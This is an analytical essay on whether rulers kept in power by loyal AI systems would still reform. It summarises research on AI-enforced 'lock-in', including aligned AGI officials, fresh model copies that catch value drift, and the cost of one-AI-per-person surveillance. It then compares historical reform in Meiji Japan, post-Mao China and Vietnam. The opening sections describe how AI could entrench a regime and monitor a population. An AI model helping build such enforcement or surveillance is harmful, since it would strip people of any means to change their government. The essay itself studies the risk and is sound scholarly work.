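# Would Rulers Made Secure by AI Still Reform? Reform from Above and the Permanence of Lock-in

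## How AI could enforce a political order, and who could still change it

Lock-in is an event after which some important feature of the long-term future is far less uncertain. Human extinction would be one example. Another, called enforcement-based lock-in, is the arrival of a political order that nobody can overturn because loyal AI systems detect and stop anyone who tries. Many past rulers wanted their order to last for ever, but foreign armies, rebellious subjects, disloyal generals and old age ended their regimes.

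Some regimes have also changed because their rulers chose to change them. Reform from above means institutional change that incumbents (the people, parties or institutions already in power) begin themselves, without a successful revolt or conquest forcing it on them. Kings have handed over powers, and ruling parties have allowed elections they could lose. Even if AI protected a ruler from every invader and plotter, the ruler might still be free to reform. How much hope this offers depends on why past rulers reformed, and on whether those reasons would still apply once a ruler had nothing to fear.

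### How AI would hold an order in place

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023) gives the fullest account of the technical case. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman wrote it for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, but their argument does not require superintelligence. They argue that if most of the world's economic and military power stood behind an AGI-run institution, it could pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. They say much less about whether anyone would want to build such an institution.

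The order needs a record of its purpose. Past rulers left written instructions, but writing loses much of what the writer thought. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never saw. An AGI that had studied a ruler's views at length could answer such questions, and so could an emulation of the ruler's brain, if that technology arrives. Both would be digital, so keeping several copies would protect them. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1% chance of corruption, a majority vote among three copies goes wrong about 0.03% of the time, and among five copies about 0.001%. A single earthquake could damage all the copies if they were close together, so they would be kept in many different places. Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could then erase the record.

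A record still needs someone or something to enforce it, and earlier regimes had to rely on people. Soldiers and officials have their own desires, such as status or survival, so a ruler has to bargain with them. Finnveden and colleagues think AGI officials could eventually be far more dependable. Developers could build them to pursue a single goal, test them in many simulated crises, and perhaps read their intentions directly from their internal computations.

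All of this depends on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the intended goals, which researchers have not solved. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a ruler needs to solve only an easy version of it. Human-level systems would be enough, their values would only have to be close to the intended ones, and they would not have to compete with less careful AI systems, because a dominant ruler could ban those. The last point seems right, but it assumes that the ruler is already dominant when the problem needs solving. If alignment fails, Finnveden and colleagues think misaligned AI systems are more likely to end up running the world than ordinary politics is to return.

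Even a well-made AI official has to learn about the world, and learning might shift its values. The proposed remedy is to consult fresh copies of the founding system, which have had no experiences that could have altered them. When a difficult decision comes up, the institution gives a fresh copy the relevant facts and asks for a ruling. It can also give several copies the same facts in different orders and treat disagreement among them as a warning sign. Supervisors with less experience would oversee systems whose work requires long experience. If some argument reliably turned the copies against the founding values, a sufficiently cautious institution could keep its AI systems away from that argument or shut down philosophical inquiry altogether, which could allow even an incoherent creed to last a very long time.

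The philosopher William MacAskill outlines the procedure in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). In his version, a dominant power writes a constitution and trains an AGI to enforce it. Every military and police robot obeys the constitution and consults that AGI in disputes. Copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that encode what a neural network has learned, are stored in several locations, and officials reload the original to check its successors. MacAskill compares this to having the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton on call in place of the Supreme Court. A single country could use the same method within its borders, and two countries could use it to enforce a treaty.

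The ruler could also monitor everyone who is not loyal, at the extreme by assigning one AGI to watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that in 2022, 10 dollars an hour rented eight AI chips that together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. At that price, watching one person around the clock would cost about 88,000 dollars a year. Computing prices have historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, so even at the slowest of those rates, the cost would fall below 15,000 dollars within ten years, when the world would probably be much richer.

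Much less surveillance might be enough, since the ruler mainly has to stop others from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power or escaping into space. If the population cannot threaten the regime, censorship could even become unnecessary, and a ruler who wanted to hear honest disagreement could safely allow it.

Finnveden and colleagues call the arguments about storage and defence solid. They are less sure that the officials can be aligned and drift prevented. They know of no decisive objection, but they cannot rule out every source of change.

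### What has ended political orders before

An obvious objection is that no government has lasted close to a million years. Finnveden and colleagues respond by going through the main causes of past instability and asking which would remain despite AI.

Foreign intervention is the most obvious way to change a political order. Hitler meant his Reich to last a thousand years, but it ended after twelve because Germany lost a war. Foreigners can also unsettle a regime by living better than its people do. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because they could see richer and happier societies abroad. Under a world government, there would be no foreign countries to invade or to offer a better example. MacAskill points to another possible barrier to intervention, defence-dominance, where holding territory is much easier than seizing it. If it persisted,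 borders could stay where they were indefinitely, even without a world government.

Ageing and death force succession, the replacement of one leader by another within the same regime, and a successor may have different ideas. Caplan thought succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Medicine might abolish ageing, and AGI systems do not age. Anders Sandberg has estimated that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without ageing, presumably because coups and wars would still have removed many of them before long. Without coups and wars, ending ageing would extend their rule by much more.

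New technology has also shifted values. Farming favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. New technology would stop shifting values at technological maturity, when all major technologies exist. Finnveden and colleagues expect its influence to fade earlier, because no invention is likely to let a powerless faction overtake a ruler who already commands any number of loyal AI systems.

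Internal rebellion takes two forms. In the first, soldiers or police launch a coup or stand aside while others do, but AI forces loyal to the ruler would do neither. In the second, rebels defeat forces that stay loyal, which is implausible if those forces are strong enough compared with the rebels.

Rulers' dependence on human supporters has also given elites such as officials, officers, clergy and allies a veto, meaning the power to stop a ruler's reform or remove the ruler. AI enforcement would abolish that veto. Because the veto has both restrained tyrants and wrecked reforms, losing it could do good or harm. It would leave a secure ruler, one who faces no serious threat of removal from abroad, from below or from insiders.

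### The ruler's own change of mind

The list omits a ruler who changes their mind. Finnveden and colleagues do not present it as complete, and elsewhere they allow for this case. An institution's values could depend only on certain people's decisions, which would make it stable against everything except those decisions. They also say that human values typically change because of hunger and other bodily conditions, age, social pressure, and new information or arguments. A secure ruler with good doctors would avoid hunger and perhaps ageing, and would feel little social pressure, but new information or arguments could still change the ruler's values.

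The economist Robin Hanson raised a related objection to an earlier book of MacAskill's. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias, 2022), he argues that immortality does not produce stable values. He points out that firms, clubs and cities outlive their members and their values still change, and that individuals change within one lifetime. The organisations are weak evidence here, since much of their change comes from new members and outside competition, and an AI-enforced order could cut off both. Individuals are stronger evidence because the point applies directly to a ruler who might live for centuries.

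The effect of a ruler's change of mind depends on whom the AI officials obey. If they follow the living ruler's instructions, a ruler who decides to free the press can do so without ministers stalling or generals objecting, and the officials who enforced censorship will enforce its repeal. Only the ruler can change such an order. If the officials instead enforce a fixed constitution, or the ruler's wishes as they stood on the founding day, the same decision counts as drift, and the fresh copies that exist to catch drift will overrule it. If the stored judge is an emulation of the ruler's younger self, the younger self's wishes always prevail. Even the ruler cannot change this second kind of order. A ruler might choose it deliberately, which is called self-binding.

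Whether both orders count as "lock-in" depends on the definition. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord used the word for a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. That definition fits an order that binds its own ruler, but poorly fits one that the ruler can still change. Finnveden and colleagues define a feature as locked in at some time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and a much smaller set of outcomes has any non-trivial probability afterwards.

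MacAskill prefers their definition, partly because an emphasis on impossibility leaves out rulers who could change course but will not, which he regards as some of the central cases. If he is right, an order that only its ruler can change is locked in to the degree that the ruler is unlikely to change it. How often comparable rulers have reformed, and why, is then evidence about whether such an order is locked in at all. One drawback, which Finnveden and colleagues admit, is that the definition treats a rash founder who locks in a first guess the same way as a society that has already reflected carefully and is unlikely to change its mind.

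MacAskill grants that a world dictator might later cede power or reflect at length, but he thinks dictatorship makes extensive reflection less likely. Moral progress often depends on having to justify one's views to people who reject them, and a dictator never has to meet such people. People who win absolute power are also more likely than average to be narcissistic or psychopathic. And a few more years in power will usually help rulers promote whatever they value.

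A government may need only a few years of security to make itself secure for far longer. In what MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity, a government that is secure for 10 years uses them to secure the next 20, and uses those to secure the next 40. After n rounds the total is 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) years, which passes a million at the seventeenth round. The risk of failure also has to fall from round to round. If each round had a 95% chance of success, only about 42% of such governments would get through all seventeen. If the risk began at 5% and halved every round, about 90% would. The risk could plausibly fall because the government would be gaining experience in building stable AI systems.

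The gradual route leaves time to reconsider. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a group could make society stable first and settle on its values later, over hundreds of years of reflection. Meanwhile, the ruler might open the order to change or close it permanently. If the yearly chances of opening and closing it stay constant at small values r and c, the probability that opening comes first is about r/(r + c). With chances of 1% and 3%, that is one in four, even if the ruler is immortal. Unlimited time to reconsider therefore doesn't guarantee reform if the ruler can also give up the power to reform.

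### Change of means and change of ends

Rulers often reform through a change of means, adopting new policies to serve the same goals, such as survival or national strength. In a change of ends, a ruler comes to want different things for their own sake. Once AI secures his rule, a king who would grant a parliament only to keep power has no reason to grant one, but a king who has come to believe that subjects should govern themselves still does.

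Political scientists have made this distinction several times, usually in writing about learning. Nye (1987), in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, separated simple learning, in which leaders change their means but not their deeper goals, from complex learning, in which they re-examine the goals too. Hall (1993), writing about British economic policy, distinguished three orders of change. A first-order change adjusts the setting of an instrument, such as an interest rate. A second-order change replaces the instruments but keeps the overall goals. A third-order change also reorders the goals, which Hall thought was relatively rare.

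Hermann (1990), in *Changing Course*, applied a similar scale to foreign policy and illustrated it with American policy in Vietnam. Sending combat troops in 1965 and later handing the fighting back to the South Vietnamese were both changes of means, because the goal was still an independent South Vietnam. The goal changed when Washington accepted that the South might fall and chose not to send troops back in.

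American leaders may have stopped wanting an independent South Vietnam, or they may only have stopped believing that they could get one. Levy (1994) notes in *Learning and foreign policy* that matching means to ends can include adopting more realistic goals. Lowering a goal in this way does not count here as a change of ends, because a secure ruler who dropped a goal as unreachable might take it up again once AI brought it within reach.

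Some goals also serve higher goals. A communist party that adopts markets appears to have changed its ends by abandoning the planned economy, but it may only have changed its means of staying in power. The goals to watch are the highest ones, which for most rulers include holding on to power. New thinking also isn't necessarily better. Levy treats incorrect learning as an important source of policy change, and a ruler's ends can change for the worse.

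In *Adaptation and Learning in Conflict Management, Reduction, and Resolution*, Bar-Siman-Tov writes that leaders adjust their means much more often than their ends, and calls far-reaching redefinition of a conflict or of the national interest extremely rare. New leaders and upheavals in the international system are among the conditions that make deeper change more likely. Hermann found that all the theories he reviewed assume failure drives change. Reform therefore seems less likely under a secure ruler, who has no successor waiting and suffers few of the failures that make other rulers lose wars or power.

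Hermann cites a more encouraging result. In eight case studies of countries that realigned their foreign policy, the political scientist Holsti rated decision-makers' personality and perceptions as a powerful explanation in seven cases, and non-military threats in only four. But those perceptions may often have been of danger.

The two kinds of change are hard to tell apart because a ruler's public words are poor evidence. Rulers describe tactical changes as changes of goals to win over foreigners, and may call a real change of goals tactical to calm their own hardliners. A better guide is which goal the ruler gives up when goals conflict. Hermann expects a real change of goals to produce statements and actions that are incompatible with the old goals. A ruler who continues a reform after seeing that it will end their rule has probably stopped putting staying in power first. Losing power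 by miscalculation is not evidence of such a change, so it matters what the ruler did after the consequence became clear.

Diaries, letters and the minutes of closed meetings also help, because the people who wrote them had a small audience and less reason to flatter. Memoirs written after a fall from power are more suspect.

Another test is whether the reform continued after the pressure ended. A ruler who drops it as soon as the danger passes was almost certainly changing means rather than goals. Continuation is harder to interpret, because reforms create officials and businesses with a stake in keeping them, who can sustain a policy long after the ruler has lost interest.

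### Four questions for the historical cases

Four questions make very different episodes comparable.

1. **Was there a threat?** If rulers reformed because they feared invasion, revolt or collapse, AI enforcement would take away their motive.
2. **Was there a new leader?** A successor can transform a regime without anyone having changed their mind. Hermann keeps this apart from "self-correcting" change, in which the people who set a course are the ones who abandon it. An ageless ruler could supply only the self-correcting kind.
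3. **Could elites stop it?** Where officials or officers could block a reform, its fate says as much about them as about the ruler.
4. **Did ends change, or only means?** A change of ends could survive the loss of every outside pressure. A change of means could survive only if it served some goal that a secure ruler still had, such as prosperity, and it would be unlikely to extend to giving up power.

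A failed reform can be a hopeful sign under the third question. If the ruler wanted the reform and the elites defeated it, AI officials who obeyed the ruler would have carried it out.

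## Meiji Japan: reform to survive foreign power

Japan's new rulers took power in 1868, early in the reign of the Emperor Meiji (1867–1912). Within about twenty years they had abolished some 260 hereditary lordships, ended the privileges of their own warrior class, and granted a constitution with an elected house of parliament. They faced a real foreign threat, but they had also only just overthrown the previous rulers, who had been reforming too. The familiar story of a farsighted ruling class reforming itself to meet that threat is therefore incomplete.

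### From Perry to the coup of 1868

The Tokugawa family had held the title of shogun, or supreme military commander, since 1603, while the emperor in Kyoto was a figurehead. The shogun directly ruled only about 15% of the country. The rest belonged to lords called daimyo, whose domains had their own armies, taxes and laws. The shogunate outlawed Christianity, barred Japanese ships from going abroad and admitted only Chinese and Dutch traders, at Nagasaki. Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng (2018), in *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence*, argue that it could impose these restrictions easily because foreign threats were weak before the 1850s.

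Britain defeated China in the First Opium War in 1842. Eleven years later, Commodore Matthew Perry sailed an American squadron into the bay of Edo (now Tokyo) and demanded that Japan open its ports or face war. The shogunate gave way. In 1858 it signed commercial treaties with the United States, the Netherlands, Russia, Britain and France. Under these "unequal treaties" Japan lost the right to set its own tariffs, and foreigners in Japan answered to their own countries' courts.

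The shogunate then began to modernise by starting a Western-style navy, approving a railway from Edo to Yokohama and, in its last years, promoting more officials on merit. The historian W. G. Beasley, whom Koyama and colleagues quote, called the programme a "blueprint" for what the Meiji government did later. The programme also hastened the shogunate's end, because Satsuma and Choshu, two strong domains in the south-west, feared in 1866 and 1867 that a reformed shogunate would soon be too strong to remove. The last shogun, Yoshinobu, tried to forestall them by handing his authority back to the emperor, expecting to remain the most powerful lord at court. In January 1868 activists from the two domains staged a coup to shut him out, and they won the civil war that followed.

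Banno and Ohno (2010), in *The Flexible Structure of Politics in Meiji Japan*, argue that the Meiji Restoration of 1868 changed who held power much more than it changed political goals. Since 1858, leaders on several sides had wanted a richer, better-armed country and some form of government by consultation.

### How samurai abolished the privileges of samurai

The historian Thomas Smith wrote in 1960, as quoted by Barker, that Japan's warrior class abolished its privileges rather than just surrendering them. That is true of the class as a whole, but its members were in conflict with one another. Yamada (2021), in *Making reform and stability compatible with each other*, describes a revolution by "peripheral elites", mostly lower-ranking samurai. Peace had turned the warriors into salaried officials, and the old army ranks had become hereditary. Men of low rank did much of the work of government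 while their superiors kept the titles and the final say. By the 1860s such men controlled policy in Satsuma and Choshu, but they still had upper samurai and daimyo above them, and a shogun above those.

The coup of 1868 was therefore a seizure of power by newcomers. The reforms of the 1870s and 1880s were closer to reform by incumbents, because by then the same men were running the country. But much of what they abolished had once restricted them.

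In 1871 the government replaced the daimyo's domains with prefectures under appointed governors. Expecting resistance, it first brought troops from Satsuma, Choshu and Tosa under the emperor's command. All the daimyo complied. More than three-quarters of the domains had debts larger than their annual revenue, and about a fifth owed more than three times their revenue, so many lords were glad to give up their domains. The government let them keep their private fortunes and gave them pensions and places in a new peerage. Only Shimazu Hisamitsu of Satsuma complained in public, and the government made him a cabinet adviser.

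Ordinary samurai fared worse. Their hereditary stipends took up more than 30% of state spending and supported about 400,000 households, nearly 5% of the population. In 1876 the government replaced the stipends with bonds, which paid too little interest for most families to live on, and took away the samurai's right to carry swords. But it also helped those with skills or money find new work. Yamada cites estimates that about 30% of former samurai entered the new state's service, where they at first held nearly 80% of public jobs. Others became teachers or took out government loans to start businesses. Of 342 state-backed ventures in one survey, 46% did well financially. More than half of samurai households eventually found an income in state employment or commerce.

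Yamada thinks the resistance failed because this selective help gave the people best able to lead a revolt something to lose, and left many of the rest with nobody to organise them. Four major revolts still broke out within about a year. Saigo Takamori, a hero of the 1868 war who had left the government, led the largest, the Satsuma Rebellion of 1877. Yamada puts his army at more than 30,000 former samurai, while Koyama and colleagues put it at 80,000. In Meiji University's *The idiosyncrasy of samurai made Meiji Ishin an unparalleled historical event*, the historian Ochiai counts 15,000 war dead in 1877 and 12,000 in the earlier civil war, very few compared with the French Revolution and the wars that resulted from it.

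Peasants also rebelled against the new land tax, conscription and compulsory schooling. As many as 100,000 farmers joined some of these uprisings. The government crushed the uprisings and often executed the ringleaders, but it also cut the land tax from 3% to 2.5% of land value in 1877 and later reduced compulsory schooling from eight years to three.

The Meiji leaders could overrule elites who would have blocked reform because they had an army and could afford to buy off their most capable opponents. A ruler with loyal AI forces would have even less to fear from such opponents, but also less reason to compensate anyone.

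### What the leaders wanted, and what they kept

The new government announced its aims in the Charter Oath of spring 1868. The oath promises assemblies and public discussion, and its last article calls for seeking knowledge throughout the world "so as to strengthen the foundations of imperial rule" (translation in *The Charter Oath*, "The World and Japan" Database). In both the oath and the slogan of the period, "enrich the country, strengthen the military", foreign learning served older goals.

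The Iwakura Mission is the best place to look for a change of mind among Japan's reformers. In 1871, months after the domains were abolished, 48 ministers and senior officials left to tour the United States and Europe for more than a year and a half. Okubo Toshimichi of Satsuma, soon the most powerful man in the government, described shipyards, cotton mills and ironworks in a letter to Saigo and concluded that he now knew why Britain was "so rich and strong". He had thought a nation grew wealthy by trading local products, but he came home convinced that the state had to build industry. Banno and Ohno rightly treat this as a turning point, but what changed was Okubo's view of the means, and his aim was still to make Japan rich and strong, as Britain was.

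Kido Takayoshi, the leading politician from Choshu, went abroad to study constitutions and most admired the German one, which gave the monarch great power. On his return in 1873 he proposed that Japan adopt "an authoritarian constitution" before it had any national assembly.

Banno and Ohno nevertheless reject the view that a despotic government put off politics for the sake of growth. They trace the ideal of public deliberation from proposals in the late 1850s for a council of a few great lords, through plans for a two-chamber assembly of lords and samurai, to the demand for an elected parliament. In their account, most leaders shared this ideal to some degree and thought the new regime would lack legitimacy without it. Even Okubo argued in November 1873 for "joint rule by sovereign and the people", according to the National Diet Library's *OKUBO Toshimichi's Opinion on Constitutional Government*.

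Yamada is more sceptical about Okubo. Historians usually regard Okubo's years in charge, from 1873 until his assassination in 1878, as more despotic than the years before or after, although some economists have cast him as a liberaliser.

The movement for popular rights was more plausibly driven by new ideals, though its motives were also mixed. Itagaki Taisuke of Tosa resigned from the government in October 1873, when Okubo's group blocked a plan that risked war with Korea. Three months later he and other former ministers petitioned for an elected parliament. Itagaki had argued for an assembly while in office, so the petition was not purely opportunistic, but it also gave him an effective way to attack the men who had beaten him. The two younger men who drafted it had studied in Britain and wanted parliament to stand above the administration. They and the students of the educator Fukuzawa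 Yukichi seem more like real converts than anyone in high office.

Okubo and Kido bargained with the movement. At Osaka in February 1875 they agreed with Itagaki to introduce constitutional government, and in April the emperor promised to establish it in stages. By the end of the year Kido and Itagaki had fallen out over how soon an assembly should meet and how much power it should have. The government also restricted the press from 1875 and public meetings from 1880.

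In the crisis of 1881, the leaders showed that they would accept a parliament as long as it could not remove them. Okuma Shigenobu, one of the senior councillors, sent the emperor a secret proposal for a British-style parliament within about two years, as the National Diet Library recounts in *Political Crisis of 1881 (Meiji14)*. In Britain the majority party chooses the ministers, so the men from Satsuma and Choshu could have lost office in an election. The public was also in uproar over the government's sale of state property in Hokkaido, and Okuma's colleagues suspected him of encouraging the uproar. In October they cancelled the sale, dismissed Okuma and had the emperor promise a parliament for 1890. Officials would design it and the emperor would decide, as the National Archives of Japan notes in *Imperial Rescript on Establishment of the National Diet*.

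The constitution of 1889 took that approach. In the National Diet Library's *The Constitution of the Empire of Japan*, sovereignty belongs to the emperor, who commands the army and navy, makes war and peace, and appoints and dismisses officials. Ministers advise the emperor and are responsible for that advice, but no article lets parliament dismiss them. Parliament cannot cut spending based on the emperor's powers unless the government agrees, and if it passes no budget, the previous year's budget applies again.

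It was still a real concession, because every law and every new tax needed parliament's consent. A government that wanted to spend more had to bargain with the parties. In 1898 the old leaders even let Okuma and Itagaki form a party cabinet, although the army and navy ministers came from outside the parties and the cabinet lasted four months.

The constitution was also an attempt by Japan's rulers to bind themselves. The emperor called it an "immutable fundamental law" and swore to his ancestors to uphold it. Only an emperor could propose an amendment, which then needed a two-thirds majority in both houses. The rulers who could have loosened its terms did not amend it for 57 years. It was first amended in 1946, when Japan was under American occupation after losing a war. AI enforcement might rule out change through foreign conquest.

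The leaders also pursued reform to get the treaties revised, since the Western powers would not place their citizens under Japanese courts until Japan had laws they recognised. Britain agreed in 1894 to give up its separate courts from 1899, and Japan regained full control of its tariffs in 1911. The reforms lasted after this pressure ended, and in 1925 parliament extended the vote to all adult men. But by then the parties had their own stake in the system, so its survival is weak evidence of what the founders had come to believe.

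### Japan before the foreign threat

In the two centuries before Perry arrived, Japan's rulers faced no serious foreign danger and had little contact with foreign ideas, which makes the period close to a natural experiment. If secure rulers tend to reform deeply, given time, there should be some sign of it in these two centuries.

The Tokugawa shogunate reformed repeatedly. In the 1720s the shogun Yoshimune cut spending, set aside some Confucian scruples about commerce, and licensed merchant guilds to control and tax them. He also eased the ban on importing Western learning unrelated to Christianity, which helped a small school of "Dutch studies" grow. Between 1787 and 1793 the chief councillor Matsudaira Sadanobu imposed another round of austerity and cancelled many samurai debts. Mizuno Tadakuni led a third programme from 1841 to 1843, which broke up the merchant guilds. Opposition to his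 attempt to take over valuable daimyo land around Edo and Osaka forced him from office.

Some domains went further. Yamada describes how debt pushed them to move away from taxing rice and to promote other crops and manufactures. Satsuma sold sugar, and Choshu became a centre of trade and finance. These projects gave able men of low rank real influence for the first time. But in Mito, a pioneer of domain reform, the upper samurai felt threatened and forced out the reforming daimyo.

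So Tokugawa Japan was far from static, and the domain reforms trained the people who later ran the country. But most of these programmes aimed to fix the existing order's finances. None of the shogunate's three reform programmes ended hereditary rank, the domains or the closure of the ports, all of which were gone within 23 years of Perry's arrival.

Koyama and colleagues model how foreign threats affect reform. They treat a country as a line. An invasion at one end does damage Λ there, and the damage falls by α for each unit of distance inland. Rulers pay for defence out of their tax revenue and lose power to a revolution if an unprotected stretch is longer than δ. The damage at distance δ is Λ − αδ. If this is positive, the ruler builds just enough strength to stop the invasion at that point; otherwise, the ruler can safely build nothing. When there are strong threats at both ends, a small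 country such as Japan does best to centralise and reform, while a very large one such as China has reasons to decentralise, and reform is more costly for it.

The rulers in this model care only about revenue, so it cannot be used to judge whether a real ruler might reform from conviction. In the model, only revolution can remove a ruler. Taken literally, this implies that if AI enforcement made revolution impossible, these rulers would build nothing, even with an enemy at the frontier.

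Yamada doubts that the foreign threat explains much, because Japan fought no war against another state until 1894 and other non-Western countries under similar threats failed to reform. This is a good argument that a threat is not enough to produce reform, but it does not show that Japan would have changed so much without one. Foreign pressure also plays a large part in Yamada's own account, in which the Opium War spurred military reform in the domains and the treaties ruined the shogunate's authority.

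The Tokugawa shoguns were never as secure as AI might make a ruler, so their record is weaker evidence about such a ruler than it first appears. The daimyo kept their own armies, and Mizuno's fall shows that even a modest attack on their interests could fail. With forces that no lord could resist, a shogun or councillor might have gone further. But Mizuno wanted the land to strengthen the shogunate, and nothing in the three programmes suggests that the reformers wanted to give up the shogunate's power.

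## China after Mao: reform after a leader's death

Japan's reformers had overthrown the previous rulers. In China, the same party and many of the same people stayed in power after Mao Zedong, their leader for about four decades, died in 1976. Within six years the party had let farmers leave the collectives, invited in foreign companies and officially condemned the last decade of Mao's rule.

### From Mao's death to the verdict on Mao

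Mao died on 9 September 1976, ten years after he launched the Cultural Revolution, a campaign against supposed enemies of socialism that wrecked much of his own party. On 6 October his chosen successor, Hua Guofeng, arrested the "Gang of Four", the radical faction around Mao's widow, Jiang Qing. Marshal Ye Jianying and other leaders helped him. The radicals had relied on Mao's protection and fell within a month of losing it.

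Hua presented himself as Mao's faithful heir. In February 1977 the party's newspapers published a pledge to uphold whatever Mao had decided and follow whatever he had instructed, which critics nicknamed the "Two Whatevers". But in practice Hua was already moving away from Mao. He raised wages, planned to buy whole factories from Japan and the West, approved study tours of Western Europe, and visited Yugoslavia to see its market socialism.

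Deng Xiaoping returned to office in July 1977. Mao had purged him in 1966, brought him back in 1973 and purged him again in April 1976. In May 1978 the reformer Hu Yaobang helped publish an essay arguing that practice is the only test of truth. The essay gave officials a Marxist reason to drop any of Mao's instructions that had failed. That December the Third Plenum, a meeting of the party's Central Committee, made economic modernisation the party's main task in place of class struggle.

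Official histories date reform from this plenum, but the rural policy it circulated still banned household contracting, in which a family farms its own plot, delivers a quota to the state and keeps the rest. At about the same time, 18 households in Xiaogang, a village in Anhui province, secretly divided up their collective's land and agreed to raise the children of any village leader who went to prison for it. Anhui's party secretary, Wan Li, tolerated such experiments. Harvests improved, and Deng spoke in favor of the experiments in May 1980. According to the economist Justin Lin's figures, household farming covered 1% of production teams in 1979, 45% in 1981 and 98% in 1983.

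The most important early reform began illegally, and local officials chose to overlook it. AI officials enforcing the party's written policy would have found the Xiaogang contract at once and cancelled it, and nobody in Beijing would have seen the harvest it produced. A ruler with such officials who wanted to learn from experiments like this one would have to permit them in advance.

The idea for the special economic zones came from provincial leaders. Guangdong was losing large numbers of people to Hong Kong, and in April 1979 its party secretary, Xi Zhongxun, asked for more freedom to trade. In 1980 the government opened four coastal zones, where foreign firms could invest on easier terms.

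In June 1981 the Central Committee passed a resolution on the party's history. It blamed Mao for the Cultural Revolution but ranked his achievements above his mistakes. Deng had insisted on this balance during the drafting. Hua, who had already lost the premiership to Zhao Ziyang, gave up the party chairmanship to Hu Yaobang at the same meeting. Deng took command of the armed forces and was plainly in charge.

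### Did reform begin with Hua or with Deng?

Ezra Vogel's 2011 biography of Deng gives the best-known account in English. Vogel describes Deng as the general manager of China's transformation, who had the authority and experience to hold the process together but no blueprint for it. He acknowledges that the opening to the outside world started under Hua.

The political scientists Frederick Teiwes and Warren Sun go much further, and in *CCP Ideology, 1976-1980* (2023) they call the power struggle between Hua and Deng imaginary. In their work on the countryside, they describe Hua as the dominant figure in rural policy for the first two years after Mao's death, and his policies as favourable to peasants. They think household farming won partly because Deng and Zhao Ziyang wanted to cut the deficit, and letting families fend for themselves cost less than Hua's spending on agriculture. Their *Hua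 Guofeng, Deng Xiaoping, and Reversing the Verdict* examines another test of loyalty to Mao, whether to clear the people who had protested in Tiananmen Square in April 1976. It finds no evidence that Hua and Deng disagreed on this, and finds that Hua was the more active of the two.

If they are right, the usual story survived because it suited the winner. Teiwes, in *Understanding Elite Politics Through Relentless Research*, warns that simple narratives take hold when the party supplies them. Opinion inside China has also shifted. In *Hua Guofeng Brought Crucial Stability After the Cultural Revolution*, Zhu (2021), a council member of a state reform institute, credits Hua and his colleagues with carrying out the people's will in 1976. A commentary from the American Foreign Policy Council adds that Deng's rural reforms get too much credit for China's growth, while the investments made under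 Hua and Mao's premier Zhou Enlai get too little.

Teiwes and Sun make the stronger case about how reform started. It is harder to believe that Hua would have carried it as far as Deng did, since household farming and the zones spread mostly while Hua was losing power. This dispute matters less for the question of secure rulers, because on either account reform had to wait until Mao was gone. If Hua began the reforms, then even an heir whom Mao had picked for loyalty started to undo Mao's policies within two years of his death. If Deng was essential, reform needed a man whom Mao had purged shortly before he died.

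Zhao Shukai offers a third explanation in *Pluralism powered China's rural reform*. He argues that rural reform depended on openness at the top, in both ideology and the distribution of power, because leaders could then consider rival proposals and local people had room to try them. Where the structure is rigid, officials only carry out uniform orders and reform is unlikely. On this view, Mao's death helped mainly because it left China without a single dominant ruler for a few years, and less because a better ruler replaced him.

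### What Deng kept

In the winter of 1978 people in Beijing began pasting up posters that called for democracy. Deng tolerated the writers while they attacked his opponents. In March 1979 the police arrested Wei Jingsheng, an electrician who had written that Deng might become a new dictator, and a court later sentenced him to 15 years in prison. The day after the arrest, Deng announced the Four Cardinal Principles, which nobody was to question: the socialist road, the dictatorship of the proletariat, the leadership of the Communist Party, and Marxism-Leninism with Mao Zedong Thought.

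He held to the third of these for the rest of his life. In 1987 he helped to force out Hu Yaobang, whom party elders thought too soft on student protest. In 1989, when demonstrators filled Tiananmen Square, Zhao Ziyang opposed martial law and lost his post. Soldiers killed at least several hundred civilians in Beijing, and some estimates run into the thousands. Three years later Deng, aged 87, toured the south to defend the market reforms against conservatives, who had gained strength from the crackdown.

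Deng wanted both growth and party rule. When some of his own protégés came to think that growth now required loosening party rule, he dropped them, which showed that he put party rule first. His goals do not seem to have changed, and even his view of how to achieve them was old. In 1962, after the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward, he had defended household farming with a proverb that a cat's colour does not matter as long as it catches mice, but Mao put a stop to the practice. The change in his goals, if there was one, was most likely his dislike of one-man rule. In August 1980 he criticised lifelong tenure and the concentration of power in one person, having suffered from both. But he wanted to protect the party from another Mao, and did not propose letting voters remove the party.

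The goals of the Chinese state nevertheless changed a great deal. Mao had put continuous revolution ahead of economic output, while Deng was willing to let some people get rich first. Nobody had to change their mind, because people with different goals replaced Mao. Deng was an insider whom Mao had purged, and an ageless ruler would have kept him out of power, or at best used him and purged him again.

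Mao could reverse course when he felt threatened. He received President Nixon in 1972, largely because he feared the Soviet Union, and China began buying Western industrial plants and equipment soon afterwards. He did not reverse course on collective farming, which was a far greater threat to farmers than to him.

### Vietnam: a veteran who reversed himself

Le Duan, who had led Vietnam's Communist Party since 1960, died on 10 July 1986. His successor, Truong Chinh, was 79 and the party's leading ideologue, and he seemed very unlikely to dismantle a planned economy. He had directed the violent land reform of the 1950s, and in 1968 he had condemned a provincial party secretary, Kim Ngoc, for letting families farm under contract.

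As general secretary, Truong Chinh threw out the draft report for that December's party congress and had it rewritten to admit the leadership's errors and to accept private business and markets. The congress adopted the new policy as Doi Moi, or "renovation". He then gave up his post along with two other veteran leaders.

Vietnam's case weakens the idea that reform needs a new generation. Truong Chinh had been near the top of the party for more than forty years and had begun to change his mind before Le Duan died. From about 1983 he toured farms and factories and gathered a group of economists who told him how badly the plan was working. Hermann calls this a "self-correcting" change, a term that fits Truong Chinh better than Deng.

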